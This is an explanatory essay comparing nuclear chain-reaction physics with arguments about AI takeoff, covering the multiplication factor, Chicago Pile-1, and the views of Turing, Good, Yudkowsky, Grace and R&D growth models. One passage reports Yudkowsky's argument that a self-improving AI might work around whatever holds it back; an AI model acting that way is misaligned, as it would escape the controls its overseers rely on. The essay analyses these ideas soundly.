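# When criticality metaphors from physics clarify or mislead arguments about AI takeoff

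## How chain reactions work, and what takeoff means

In nuclear physics, criticality is the condition in which a chain reaction just sustains itself. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed the term, along with "chain reaction" and "critical mass", to argue about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Alan Turing compared minds to atomic piles in 1950, and the statistician I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. The idea is that AI that helps build better AI might behave like uranium, where a small change in one number can turn a reaction that dies out into one that grows on its own. How well the comparison holds depends on physical details that the popular picture of a chain reaction leaves out.

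### Fission and the multiplication factor

A chain reaction in uranium begins when the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom captures a neutron, one of the two kinds of particle in an atomic nucleus. The nucleus becomes unstable and splits into two large fragments, a process called fission. Fission releases energy and more neutrons, about 2.5 on average according to Wellerstein's *Critical mass* (2015). Each of these neutrons may cause another fission, but many escape through the surface of the material or enter nuclei that absorb them without splitting.

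The course of a chain reaction depends on how many new fissions each fission causes on average. Physicists call this number the multiplication factor, or k. The University of Idaho's *Neutron multiplication factor*, a textbook chapter, defines k equivalently as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. When k is below one, the system is subcritical and the reaction fades. When k equals one, it is critical and the reaction holds steady. When k is above one, it is supercritical and the reaction grows. "Critical" doesn't imply danger here, as it often does in everyday use. A power station running at constant output is critical the whole time, and its operators make it slightly supercritical to raise the power.

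If each fission causes k more on average, N fissions become N × kⁿ after n generations. With k = 2, one fission leads to 1,024 after ten generations and about 10²⁴ after eighty, roughly half the number of atoms in a kilogram of plutonium. Wellerstein estimates that a kiloton-range explosion lasts 50 to 80 generations. With k = 1.0006, the value in the first reactor, the reaction takes about 1,155 generations to double. With k = 0.9, it falls to one percent of its starting rate in 44 generations.

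The formula measures time in generations, which vary in length. Calculating growth per second also requires the generation time, the time from a fission to the fissions it causes. Wellerstein puts this on the order of a nanosecond in a bomb. In a reactor the average is closer to a tenth of a second, for reasons explained below. So k determines whether a reaction will grow and by how much per generation, but reactions with the same k can differ in speed by a factor of roughly a hundred million.

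### A subcritical pile with a neutron source

A subcritical pile can still be very active. Uranium nuclei occasionally split spontaneously, so a few new neutrons are always starting chains of their own. Suppose this source supplies S neutrons in each generation. The current generation then contains S new neutrons, plus kS descended from the last generation's supply, plus k²S from the one before that, and so on. The sum S(1 + k + k² + …) equals S/(1 − k). The Department of Energy's *Subcritical Multiplication Factor* gives an example in which the source supplies 100 neutrons per generation, k is 0.6, and the population levels off at 250 neutrons per generation.

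As k approaches one, the multiple climbs steeply:

| k | Steady activity, as a multiple of the source | Generations for activity to halve once the source is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 |

Increasing k from 0.99 to 0.999, a change of less than one percent, raises the pile's output tenfold. But the pile still depends on its neutron source as much as it did at 0.9. If the source is removed, the reaction dies out in either case, though more slowly at 0.999. An observer who sees only a large rise in output therefore cannot tell whether it comes from strong amplification or self-sustaining growth.

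Reactor operators can predict when a reactor will become critical because they know how the neutron count grows as k approaches 1. They plot the inverse of the count, which shrinks in proportion to 1 − k and reaches zero at the critical point. In an example from the Department of Energy's training handbook *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)* (1993), pulling the control rods out by 12 inches raises the count from 50 to 500 per second. The inverse falls to a tenth of its first value, and extending the line through the two points to zero gives criticality at about 13 inches.

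Enrico Fermi's team used this method in 1942 while stacking Chicago Pile-1, the first reactor, one layer at a time. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) lists the readings from a metal foil at the centre of the pile: 42 counts a minute at layer 15, 470 at layer 36, 4,400 at layer 51 and 12,400 at layer 54. Layers 52 to 54 nearly tripled the count. Some of the increase came from the pile's greater size alone, so Fermi divided the square of an effective radius by the count. That quantity fell steadily from 390, and its trend projected to zero at about the 56th layer. The crew stopped at the 57th. Herbert Anderson, the physicist who ran the night shift, recalled in his memoir *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard* that the builders always had a good idea of how much remained to do.

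### Why there is no single critical mass

In ordinary speech, "critical mass" means enough of something, but in physics the amount depends on the material's shape, density and surroundings. Wellerstein complains that people look up the figure for uranium-235, find 50 kilograms, and take that for the amount that starts a reaction. That figure applies to a solid bare sphere at normal density. Surrounding the sphere with a heavy metal shell that bounces escaping neutrons back (a reflector, or in a bomb a tamper) reduces the amount needed for a bomb to 10 to 15 kilograms. Dissolving the uranium in water lowers the critical mass much further. Conversely, 50 kilograms in a hollow sphere or a long cylinder can be safe.

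All of these conditions act through k, by changing the chance that a neutron finds another nucleus it can split:

- **Size and shape.** Neutrons escape through the surface, and a larger body has less surface for its volume. As the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory* explains, a larger reactor therefore generally loses a smaller fraction of its neutrons. A sphere loses fewer than a ring of the same weight.
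- **Density.** The Nagasaki bomb held 6.2 kilograms of plutonium, well under the bare-sphere figure of about 10. High explosives squeezed it to some two and a half times its normal density, and the same metal became supercritical.
- **Moderator.** Slow neutrons are easier for a uranium-235 nucleus to capture than fast ones. Fermi's pile was mostly graphite because carbon slows neutrons down while absorbing few of them.
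- **Purity.** Stray elements soak up neutrons. Fermi thought that finding enough sufficiently pure graphite and uranium had probably been the greatest single difficulty of the project. His team even built the pile inside a balloon-cloth tent, so that they could pump out the air if k fell short. They never needed to.

A plutonium assembly can go critical without anyone adding plutonium, as happened in a fatal accident at Los Alamos. The physicist Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold a reflector just clear of a plutonium core. The screwdriver slipped, the reflector dropped into place, and the assembly briefly went critical.

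Passing the threshold also doesn't determine how much energy the reaction releases. Wellerstein notes that a bare critical sphere of uranium would probably just push itself a few feet apart, and then the reaction would stop. Even in the Nagasaki bomb, only about one of the 6.2 kilograms of plutonium underwent fission before the explosion drove the rest too far apart. In both cases, the reaction ends because it changes the material's density and shape, on which k depends.

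### Prompt and delayed neutrons

More than 99 percent of the neutrons from fission, called prompt neutrons, appear at once. The rest, about 0.65 percent for uranium-235, are delayed because they come from fission fragments that first have to undergo radioactive decay. The Department of Energy handbook sorts these delayed neutrons into six groups, with half-lives from about a quarter of a second to nearly a minute.

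Delayed neutrons make up less than 1% of the total, but they matter because their delays are very long by nuclear standards. In a graphite pile, a prompt neutron takes about a thousandth of a second to cause the next fission. A delayed neutron is delayed by about 13 seconds, averaged over the handbook's six groups. Averaged over all neutrons, that delay adds 0.0065 × 13, or roughly 0.08 seconds, to the generation time, making it about eighty times longer.

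Delayed neutrons slow the reaction only while it depends on them. When k is 1.003, prompt neutrons account for 99.35 percent of that, or about 0.9965, so the prompt chains on their own are subcritical. Each one dies out, and the reaction grows only as fast as delayed neutrons start new chains, much as the outside source does in the subcritical pile. Once k passes about 1.0065, prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction alone, and it grows at prompt speed. This is called prompt criticality. According to the handbook, a reactor in that state could increase its power by several thousand percent in under a second, and is likely to suffer damage even as it approaches that state.

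The usable range above k = 1 is therefore about 0.65 percent wide, and narrower for plutonium-239, whose delayed share is only about 0.2 percent. According to the handbook, the growth rate changes smoothly through prompt criticality, the upper end of this range; the name marks a convenient point in the transition from one time scale to another. The rate does climb quickly as k rises. In one of the handbook's worked examples, a reactor at k = 1.0025 multiplies its power by 2.7 every 18 seconds, which is still slow enough for machinery and people to act on.

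Passing prompt criticality is very dangerous for a reactor, but it does not make the reactor a bomb. A bomb has to stay supercritical, with a much larger k and much shorter generations, until it has released a great deal of energy.

### Chicago Pile-1

Fermi's pile stood in a squash court under the stands of a University of Chicago sports ground. It contained nearly 400 tons of graphite, over six tons of uranium metal and 34 tons of uranium oxide, according to the Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical*. Strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, served as control rods, and any one of them could keep the pile below critical.

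On 2 December 1942 the physicist George Weil drew the last rod out in steps while a pen traced the neutron count on paper. *The First Pile* (Allardice and Trapnell, 1946), an early history that drew on interviews with the scientists present, reports that from mid-morning onwards the count rose at each step and then levelled off, as it must in a subcritical pile with a source. Fermi correctly predicted each movement of the instruments. After the final pull, in mid-afternoon, the count kept rising.

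With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006. Fermi reported that the activity then doubled roughly every minute and took about two minutes to grow by a factor of 2.7 (the relaxation time). Theoretical estimates are close to both figures. At 1,155 generations per doubling and 0.08 seconds per generation, the doubling time should be about a minute and a half. The handbook's more careful formula, which accounts for the quicker-decaying fragments mattering more while power is rising, gives 68 seconds. If every neutron had been prompt, the same k would have doubled the activity in little more than one second.

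Fermi found the pile "rather easy" to hold at a constant level, and attributed this to the delayed neutrons. An operator only had to push a rod in or out by a centimetre or two occasionally. The pile had gone about a tenth of the way from critical to prompt critical.

Accounts of the first run disagree about almost everything else. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* is an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of superhuman AI. In its account, the radioactivity doubles every two minutes for 28 minutes and ends about 16,000 times higher. The two minutes match Fermi's relaxation time, not his doubling time, although the first run may have been slower than the pile's maximum rate if some of the rod was still inside.

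The 28-minute figure goes back at least to Allardice and Trapnell, who wrote that the reaction started at 3:25 p.m. and stopped at 3:53. But a footnote to their text in the Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) moves the official start to 3:36, based on Anderson's account, which would leave 17 minutes. Physics Today's *First self-sustaining nuclear reactor* (2015) gives 4.5 minutes as the time the pile ran critical. Anderson remembered Fermi announcing that the pile was critical, waiting a minute, then another, and ordering the shutdown. Some of these figures may be measured from the last movement of the rod and others from the announcement. Accounts also differ on how the reaction ended. In Fermi's report the automatic safety device stopped it, while in the popular histories he gave the order himself.

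Fermi's measurements allow a rough check on the 16,000-fold figure. His conversion from foil counts to power implies that the unfinished pile, at 54 layers and with no cadmium in it, was already producing about 0.003 watts. The first run ended at about half a watt. If the finished pile was at or above the earlier level before the last pull, which seems likely given how close to critical it was, then the activity rose less than 200-fold, in seven or eight doublings. That would fit a run of several minutes at the maximum rate, or a longer one with the rod partly in, but not a 16,000-fold rise. The physical point about the margin depends on the values of k and the delayed fraction, which are much more certain than the stopwatch figures.

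### Takeoff, and a test for analogies

Physics helps distinguish three terms that are easily confused in the AI debate. Recursive self-improvement is AI contributing to the research that produces better AI, however strong or weak the effect. An intelligence explosion is the much stronger case in which each improvement speeds up the next so much that AI's abilities rapidly go far beyond the human level. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, by any route. It is fast if it takes days to months and slow if it takes years or more, though some authors draw the lines elsewhere. Recursive self-improvement can continue without an explosion, much as fissions can keep causing other fissions in a pile that will never reach a self-sustaining chain reaction. An accelerating process might also take years if each round took long enough.

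The philosopher of science Mary Hesse offers a useful way to frame the question of whether any of this carries over from uranium to AI. Her *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963) divides an analogy into three parts. The positive analogy consists of the properties that two things are known to share, the negative analogy of those known to differ, and the neutral analogy of those whose status is not yet established. When a gas is modelled as a collection of billiard balls, for example, motion and impact belong to the positive analogy, while colour and hardness belong to the negative. Hesse thought the neutral analogy made a model worth having in science because it suggests new things to test. It is also where an argument can go wrong unnoticed, when someone treats an open question as an established similarity.

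A familiar classroom demonstration of fission shows how a model can look like a chain reaction while getting the mechanism largely wrong. A teacher covers a floor with mousetraps, balances two ping-pong balls on each, and drops in one more ball. Within seconds every trap seems to have gone off. *You Don't Have to Be a Mouse to Be Wary of Mousetraps*, a blog post from the Federation of American Scientists, examines slow-motion films of the demonstration. Most of the traps go off because other traps land on them or slide into them, while the balls, which represent neutrons, do little. In real fission, the fragments never split other nuclei. The walls around the traps also send every ball back, like a perfect reflector. For decades audiences had no reason to suspect these flaws. The post suggests gluing the traps down and letting some balls escape, so that the spacing and number of traps would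 matter for the same reasons as in real fission.

With AI, the positive analogy includes at least the feedback, since a better system can help to make the next one. The negative analogy includes how well the numbers are known, because an engineer can look up the delayed neutron fraction of uranium-235 in a handbook and no such table exists for research. Much of what people dispute about takeoff is in the neutral part, including how strong the feedback is, how long each round takes, whether one unit of research effort is as good as another, whether something scarce holds the process back, and where the boundary of the system lies.

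## Who compared AI to a chain reaction, and what they argued

### Chains of ideas and chains of machines

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) introduced the comparison in reply to an objection from Ada Lovelace, who wrote about Charles Babbage's designs for a mechanical computer in the 1840s. She held that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. Turing illustrated her point with two images. In the first, a machine given an idea responds and then falls quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. In the second, the machine is like an atomic pile below critical size, and the idea is like a neutron that enters from outside and causes a disturbance that dies away. In a large enough pile, however, the disturbance would very likely grow until it destroyed the pile.

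Turing then asked whether minds behave in a similar way. He thought most human minds were subcritical, since an idea presented to one produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. A "smallish proportion" were supercritical and might turn a single idea into a whole theory. He thought animal minds were very definitely subcritical. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical, and left the question open.

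In this version, k corresponds to the number of new ideas that each idea prompts, while the mind stays the same. No machine in the passage builds or improves another, and a supercritical mind in Turing's sense could belong to any inventive mathematician. Size is what matters in his pile, but he did not suggest that a bigger machine would be enough. A little further on, he wrote that the problem was mainly one of programming. He described the pile passage and the one after it as "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than convincing arguments.

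In a lecture of December 1949, later printed in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann considered automata that assemble other automata from a stock of standard parts. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, which suggests that each generation of machines must be simpler than the last. Yet living things reproduce, and their descendants have become far more complicated over evolutionary time. To reconcile these observations, von Neumann proposed a "critical size", which he guessed to be in the millions of parts. An automaton below this size can make only simpler automata, but above it the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive", with each automaton producing others more capable than itself.

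In von Neumann's account, passing the critical size makes growth in complexity possible but does not guarantee it. He did not mention uranium here or make any claim about speed. He also warned that the idea would stay vague until someone properly defined "complication". Later writers face the same difficulty whenever they call one machine more intelligent than another.

### Good's explosion, with and without a critical size

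I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, gave the "intelligence explosion" its name. Yudkowsky (2013) quotes Good's 1965 paragraph on the idea in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design machines better than itself. Good wrote that the result would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

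The argument is sound until its last step, which needs an assumption about the size of successive improvements. Suppose the first machine can design one that is 10 percent better, the second can add only another 5 points, the third 2.5, and so on. The machines would keep improving forever but never become more than 20 percent better than the first. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky also quotes, calls the missing assumption the proportionality thesis: within some class of systems, an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Good names no quantity that has to pass a critical value. When he writes "unquestionably," he assumes that successive improvements will not shrink in this way. In a pile, k measures the corresponding ratio between successive generations of neutrons.

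Yudkowsky's quotation also omits a condition that Good attached. In the longer quotation in Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity*, Good ends by calling the machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Good did not treat loss of control as part of what "explosion" means.

Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a paper based on a lecture at IBM, wrote that a good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then "clearly occur". He added that probably no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was "somewhere near to the critical size", and that, if so, the transition from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones would be very short.

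Good didn't say what the critical size was, though his repeated comparisons with the number of neurons in the human cortex suggest something on that scale. He also didn't explain why a machine should become useful and able to improve on itself at about the same size. But he didn't think the transition had to be abrupt. He considered work on simulating intelligence with general-purpose computers especially important because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

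### Yudkowsky's pile

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky in effect combined Turing's analogy of the atomic pile with Good's idea of machines that design better machines. He did so in blog posts from a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which were collected in a 2013 book under both their names. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, dated 24 November 2008, he used the story of Chicago Pile-1 to show that even a regular, repeating process can produce a discontinuity. He wrote that there was "one hell of a big difference" between a neutron multiplication factor (k) of 0.9994 and one of 1.0006.

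Two piles with these values diverge gradually, without a jump in either, and differ sharply only in where they end up. Suppose both start from zero activity and have the same weak neutron source. After 100 generations, the supercritical pile is only about 6 percent more active than the subcritical one. After 1,155 generations it is twice as active. After 11,550 it is about a thousand times as active and still growing, while the subcritical pile has levelled off.

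Yudkowsky called the analogy "inexact", partly because a nuclear pile repeats the same event, while nobody can apply the same software improvement to the same line of code over and over. Each improvement has to be new, so he did not expect a self-improving AI to follow a smooth exponential curve at a calculable rate. He thought it might still make sense to ask, at a very coarse level, about the AI's average multiplication factor, meaning roughly how many further improvements each improvement sets off.

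Readers disputed what the story proved. One commented that Fermi had a powerful model and used it to predict where the threshold lay, and that in this debate Hanson was the one claiming to have such a model. Another answered that Hanson had only drawn a rough line through several historical events, but conceded that Yudkowsky had no mathematical model either. The first reader still had a point, because Hanson could accept everything in the story of the pile. The story shows that a small change in one number can matter enormously, but it doesn't show whether AI research has such a number.

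On 2 December, in *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky made a stronger claim about speed. When an AI does the research that improves it, the improved AI does the next round of research. He expected such a loop either to peter out rapidly or to "go FOOM", the debate's term for an explosive takeoff. Anything in between would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, and he compared reaching that middle ground to flying through a keyhole.

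To illustrate the closed loop, Yudkowsky contrasted a constant investment, whose returns grow as y = mt, with reinvested returns, which follow dy/dt = my and grow exponentially. A commenter objected that m can take any value, so the equation doesn't distinguish fast growth from slow. At 1 percent a year a quantity doubles in about 69 years, and at 1 percent an hour it doubles in under three days. In reply to a related complaint, Yudkowsky said he could not predict the trajectory, only that it would probably fall outside the narrow range of human timescales. That is reasonable if nobody knows anything about the speed. But at least the starting speed is human because, as another reader pointed out, humans do all the early work of improving the AI, and for a time it would still rely on the human economy for parts.

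Whether a feedback loop reaches a threshold depends on its strength, and Yudkowsky did not think its existence alone settled anything. When a commenter remarked that chip engineers already used computers to design better chips, he proposed a test of that loop's strength in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. How much would progress slow if Intel's engineers had only 1998 computers? How much would it speed up if they had 2018 computers, in sealed boxes that revealed none of 2018's knowledge? He couldn't answer, since he did not work at Intel.

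By 2013 he had turned the question into one for economists. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* opens its main argument with the pile, and a footnote explains that he intends no argument by analogy, only a simple process on the way to a more complicated one. He describes k as the "return on investment" for neutrons. The corresponding quantity for AI is the return on cognitive reinvestment, or how much further improvement in thinking comes from spending better thinking on the task of improving it. He sketches three scenarios, in which k stands loosely for that return:

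- **k below one, the "intelligence fizzle".** Most problems need exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, so w units of work yield only log(w) of improvement. With 1,000 units and natural logarithms, the first return is about 6.908. Adding that to the original work raises the return to 6.915, and further reinvestment hardly changes it.
- **k slightly above one, the "intelligence combustion".** AI joins a world economy that already reinvests its discoveries and grows roughly exponentially. Growth speeds up gradually, perhaps to doubling times of between a month and a year. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, without Hanson's confirmation.
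- **Prompt k well above one, the "intelligence explosion".** An AI rewrites its own software or acquires more hardware and puts the gains straight back into improving itself, without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories.

These labels mix the strength of the feedback with its timing. "Prompt" describes how soon the returns arrive, and an AI could have large returns that arrive slowly. In the combustion scenario, the value of k also depends on how long a round of reinvestment takes. The same economy, growing 3 percent a year, has a k of 1.03 if a round takes one year and about 1.8 if it takes twenty. Only the threshold at one does not depend on the length of a round. Yudkowsky himself cautioned that the three scenarios combine several dimensions that may be independent into one spectrum.

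He also argued that AI differs from uranium because an AI that seeks to improve its position may work around whatever is holding it back, whereas uranium bricks cannot push a cadmium rod back out of the pile. He therefore thought the problem resembled existing economics more than existing physics.

### The comparison since 2025

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares return to the pile, arguing both from its narrow safety margin and from how Fermi's team avoided disaster. They think the team succeeded because Fermi understood the process before he started it, even though it took few of the precautions people would now expect. They then imagine a world where nobody understands the process, in a dialogue between Galileo's characters Salviati and Simplicio. Simplicio says that every such process runs into a limit, and that there is no need to worry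 while scientists cannot agree where the threshold lies. Salviati replies that the limit may not be low, and that the disagreement shows how little anyone knows.

Salviati is right that not knowing where a threshold lies is no reason to think it is far away, but it is also no reason to think it is near. His evidence that a threshold exists at all is the observed jump in the bricks' power when someone brings them together. Anyone who uses the dialogue to argue about AI needs a corresponding measurement of AI research.

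Turchin and Denkenberger note in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* that people often compare recursive self-improvement to the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon. Weapons are designed to have a high k and very short generations, so anyone who starts from this comparison has already assumed speed and destructive power, which a pile need not have.

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, gives the simplest version of the comparison. Uranium at critical mass sustains its own reaction without a further push from outside, and Tang places AI's equivalent at the moment when a model no longer needs humans to train a stronger successor, which then builds a stronger one still. "Once lit, it does not stop," Tang says. But even a critical reactor stops when someone inserts a control rod. Removing humans from AI research is also like removing a reactor's neutron source, after which the reaction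 continues or fades depending on k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes. AI that did all its own research might still find smaller and smaller improvements, and the process would fade.

Sceptics can also use the language of thresholds. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". He accepts that the loop has a critical strength but denies that AI is close to it. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, uses "threshold" to mean the point at which a model can build better versions of itself without human guidance. An AI could reach that point even if its self-improvement loop were too weak to sustain itself. The article includes a drawing of a bomb made of circuitry, although Scribner adds that passing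 this threshold is not dangerous by itself.

### Four claims in one metaphor

Writers have used the chain reaction to make at least four claims: that a threshold exists, that little is visible below it, that growth beyond it is too fast for people to react to, and that the change is large as well as sudden. Only the first is true of a uranium pile without qualification.

| Claim | In a uranium pile |
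|---|---|
| A threshold exists | Yes, at k = 1 |
| Little shows below it | True of useful power, false of the neutron count |
| Growth beyond it outruns human reaction | Only near or above prompt criticality |
| The change is large as well as sudden | Not in general; Chicago Pile-1 stopped at about half a watt |

People can hold these claims separately. Von Neumann asserted a threshold but made none of the other claims. Good wrote in 1965 that human intelligence would be "left far behind", which asserts a large change but not a threshold. He came closest to making all four claims in his 1959 paper, where machines are useless below the critical size and exceedingly good very soon after it.

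The claim about human reaction does not depend on nuclear physics. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) quotes the physicist Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, who argues that the process speeds up as AI does more of the research, because AI works much faster than people do. That speed-up would occur even if the feedback were too weak to sustain itself. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* keeps Good's phrase but defines it by pace, as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. Part of the expected speed-up comes from copying, since only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research and automation could add the equivalent of millions more. That increase would help even if each new generation of AI did little to improve the next. Rapid progress alone would therefore not show whether AI research had passed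 a critical point.

### Two nuclear discontinuities

The claim that the change is large draws much of its appeal from the history of the bomb. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, shows that this history is a poor guide to what happens in a pile. In 1940 no explosive was even twice as potent as TNT. Five years later the best one was 4,500 times as potent, and by 1960 the figure had risen to 5 million. That jump occurred in the history of a technology, whereas Yudkowsky's analogy concerns a single pile that quickly goes from nearly inert to extremely reactive as someone adds material.

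Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, points out that older explosives also worked by chain reactions, so chain reactions alone cannot explain the jump in potency. The jump came from the change from chemical to nuclear energy, two natural sources with very different characteristic scales and nothing available in between. She sees no obvious counterpart in AI to that change.

Grace considers whether the two discontinuities might still be connected, since the need for a critical mass may have prevented anyone from making small, feeble nuclear weapons that would have filled the gap between TNT and the bomb. This can be at most a tiny part of the explanation, because physicists discovered fission only in 1938, and before then nobody knew that concentrating fissile uranium mattered. The first nuclear explosion followed within seven years. Even if weapons had grown stronger gradually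 over that time, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the historical rate. Grace allows that there may be an important analogy between AI and nuclear weapons. She warns against vaguely remembering that the two are analogous and that the bomb was an extremely abrupt development, then concluding that AI is especially likely to be one too.

*Hard Takeoff* does contain a possible counterpart to the change from chemical to nuclear energy. Yudkowsky argued there that computing hardware had advanced far beyond AI theory, leaving the world with very fast computers that nobody knew how to use for thinking. Getting AI right might then produce a "huge, discontinuous jolt" as high-grade thought moved to computer speed. Unlike the pile analogy, this argument gives a reason to expect a large change. But it is about unused hardware, so it could be correct even if AI could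 not improve itself, and evidence of strong feedback in AI research would not help confirm it.

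## What plays the part of the multiplication factor in AI research

Finding a counterpart of k in AI research requires an equation for how progress depends on research effort. *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) presents one for technology in general, and several recent models of recursive self-improvement start from it. Jones wanted to fix earlier models in which an economy with more researchers grows faster. Those models didn't match the record of industrialised countries, where research effort had risen for decades but growth rates had not.

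### Jones's equation

In the notation of Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the equation reads:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, L is the amount of research effort, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The two exponents do most of the work:

- **λ (lambda)** is how strongly the pace of progress responds to more research effort at one time. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. In practice they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate, so λ is usually lower. At λ = 0.6, doubling the effort raises the pace by about half.
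- **β (beta)** is how fast further progress becomes harder as technology advances. If β were zero, a fixed team would improve A by the same percentage every year. At β = 0.75, each doubling of A cuts the team's percentage growth by about 40 percent.

The key quantity for self-improvement is the ratio λ/β, called the returns to research, or r. Each time A doubles, keeping its percentage growth rate steady takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort. That is four times as much at r = 0.5, twice as much at r = 1, and about 1.4 times as much at r = 2. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, define r as the number of times software doubles when the cumulative research effort doubles. The two definitions agree when effort and technology both grow at steady rates.

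### Whether ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence that β is above zero comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They divided the growth rate of a technology by the number of researchers working on it and tracked the result over time. In their most striking case, computer chips, transistor density kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 this took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, a critical essay in Asterisk, summarises two more of their cases. American crop yields grew by a steady 1.5 percent a year between 1969 and 2009, while research effort rose 6-fold to 24-fold, depending on the crop. Across the economy, research effort has risen 20-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed.

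These findings show only that β is above zero. People sometimes take them as a refutation of the intelligence explosion, but the threshold depends on how β compares with λ. In Jones's equation, steady growth with steadily rising effort implies that r equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of the effort. The figures above give an r of about 0.2 to 0.3 for crops and about 5 for chips, because each doubling of chip density took only about 14 percent more effort than the last. So ideas can get harder to find for forty years in a field where r is far above one. Chip density still did not explode, because people did the research and their number did not grow in proportion to chip density.

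Some economists dispute the finding. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) counts patents instead of inferring ideas from growth. It finds that patents per unit of research input are rising on average, but that firms grow less for a given amount of patenting than they once did. According to Asterisk, the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending has risen by half since 1977, though the data are too variable to rule out no change, and breakthrough patents per dollar have tripled. *The Rising Returns to R&D*, a 2025 Census Bureau working paper, finds that the returns to research in American manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018. It attributes the disappointing growth to innovations becoming obsolete sooner and to stronger technological rivalry.

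If these critics are right, part of the apparent β in economy-wide data comes from difficulty getting inventions to market. That would make the economy-wide figures too pessimistic for AI research, since a laboratory can use a better training method in its own work without selling it. But a patent count doesn't show how much each patent adds to A. The criticism is also weaker for chips, where Bloom and colleagues measured transistor density rather than sales. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies of software and AI algorithms have also found β above zero. The evidence that progress gets harder is therefore fairly strong, but how much harder varies enormously between fields.

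### When AI does the research

As long as people do the research, L does not depend on A. If β is above zero, a fixed number of researchers will make ever slower percentage progress. Jones thought that growth had stayed exponential because the population, and with it the number of researchers, had grown exponentially.

Suppose instead that AI does all the research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study this case in a model with many sectors. Ord's simplified version treats A as the efficiency of AI software. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the research effort is

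L = C × A

where C is the computing hardware devoted to research. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Ord notes that Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec in 1999 did the same in their models of AI speeding up improvements in computer hardware.

With C held constant, an exponent of exactly one gives exponential growth. A higher exponent makes the percentage growth rate rise as A rises, and a lower one makes it fall. The exponent exceeds one when λ exceeds β, that is, when r is above one. This is because each doubling of A doubles research effort, while keeping the growth rate steady requires 2^(1/r) times as much effort. That factor is about 2.4 at r = 0.8, so the growth rate falls, and about 1.4 at r = 2, so it rises.

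Eth and Davidson illustrate the two outcomes with AI researchers that write papers. At first the hardware can run one AI, which writes one paper a month. Two papers' worth of ideas double the AI's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after it 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If they take only 3 papers and then 4.5, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and the number of AIs in the model becomes infinite eight months after the start.

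Singular growth, in which A reaches infinity at a finite date, is a property of the equation, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects it to happen. It also depends on the assumption that dA/dt is a power of A. Ord points out that if dA/dt = A log(A) instead, A grows faster than any exponential but is still finite at every date. Eth and Davidson defend the power law by pointing to industries in which costs fell by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, sometimes for decades. They concede that the evidence for AI is mostly indirect and that a mistake here could overturn their analysis. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* also objects that these models keep λ constant however many researchers there are, although automation would raise the number far beyond anything yet observed.

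The meaning of A matters too. Ord points out that if A is efficiency, the model describes an explosion of labour, with ever more copies of an equally able researcher. It leaves out the possibility that the researchers become cleverer, so he regards it as something like a lower bound. Eth and Davidson try to include cleverness by counting an improvement in ability as a doubling of software if it adds as much to AI's intellectual output as running twice as many copies would.

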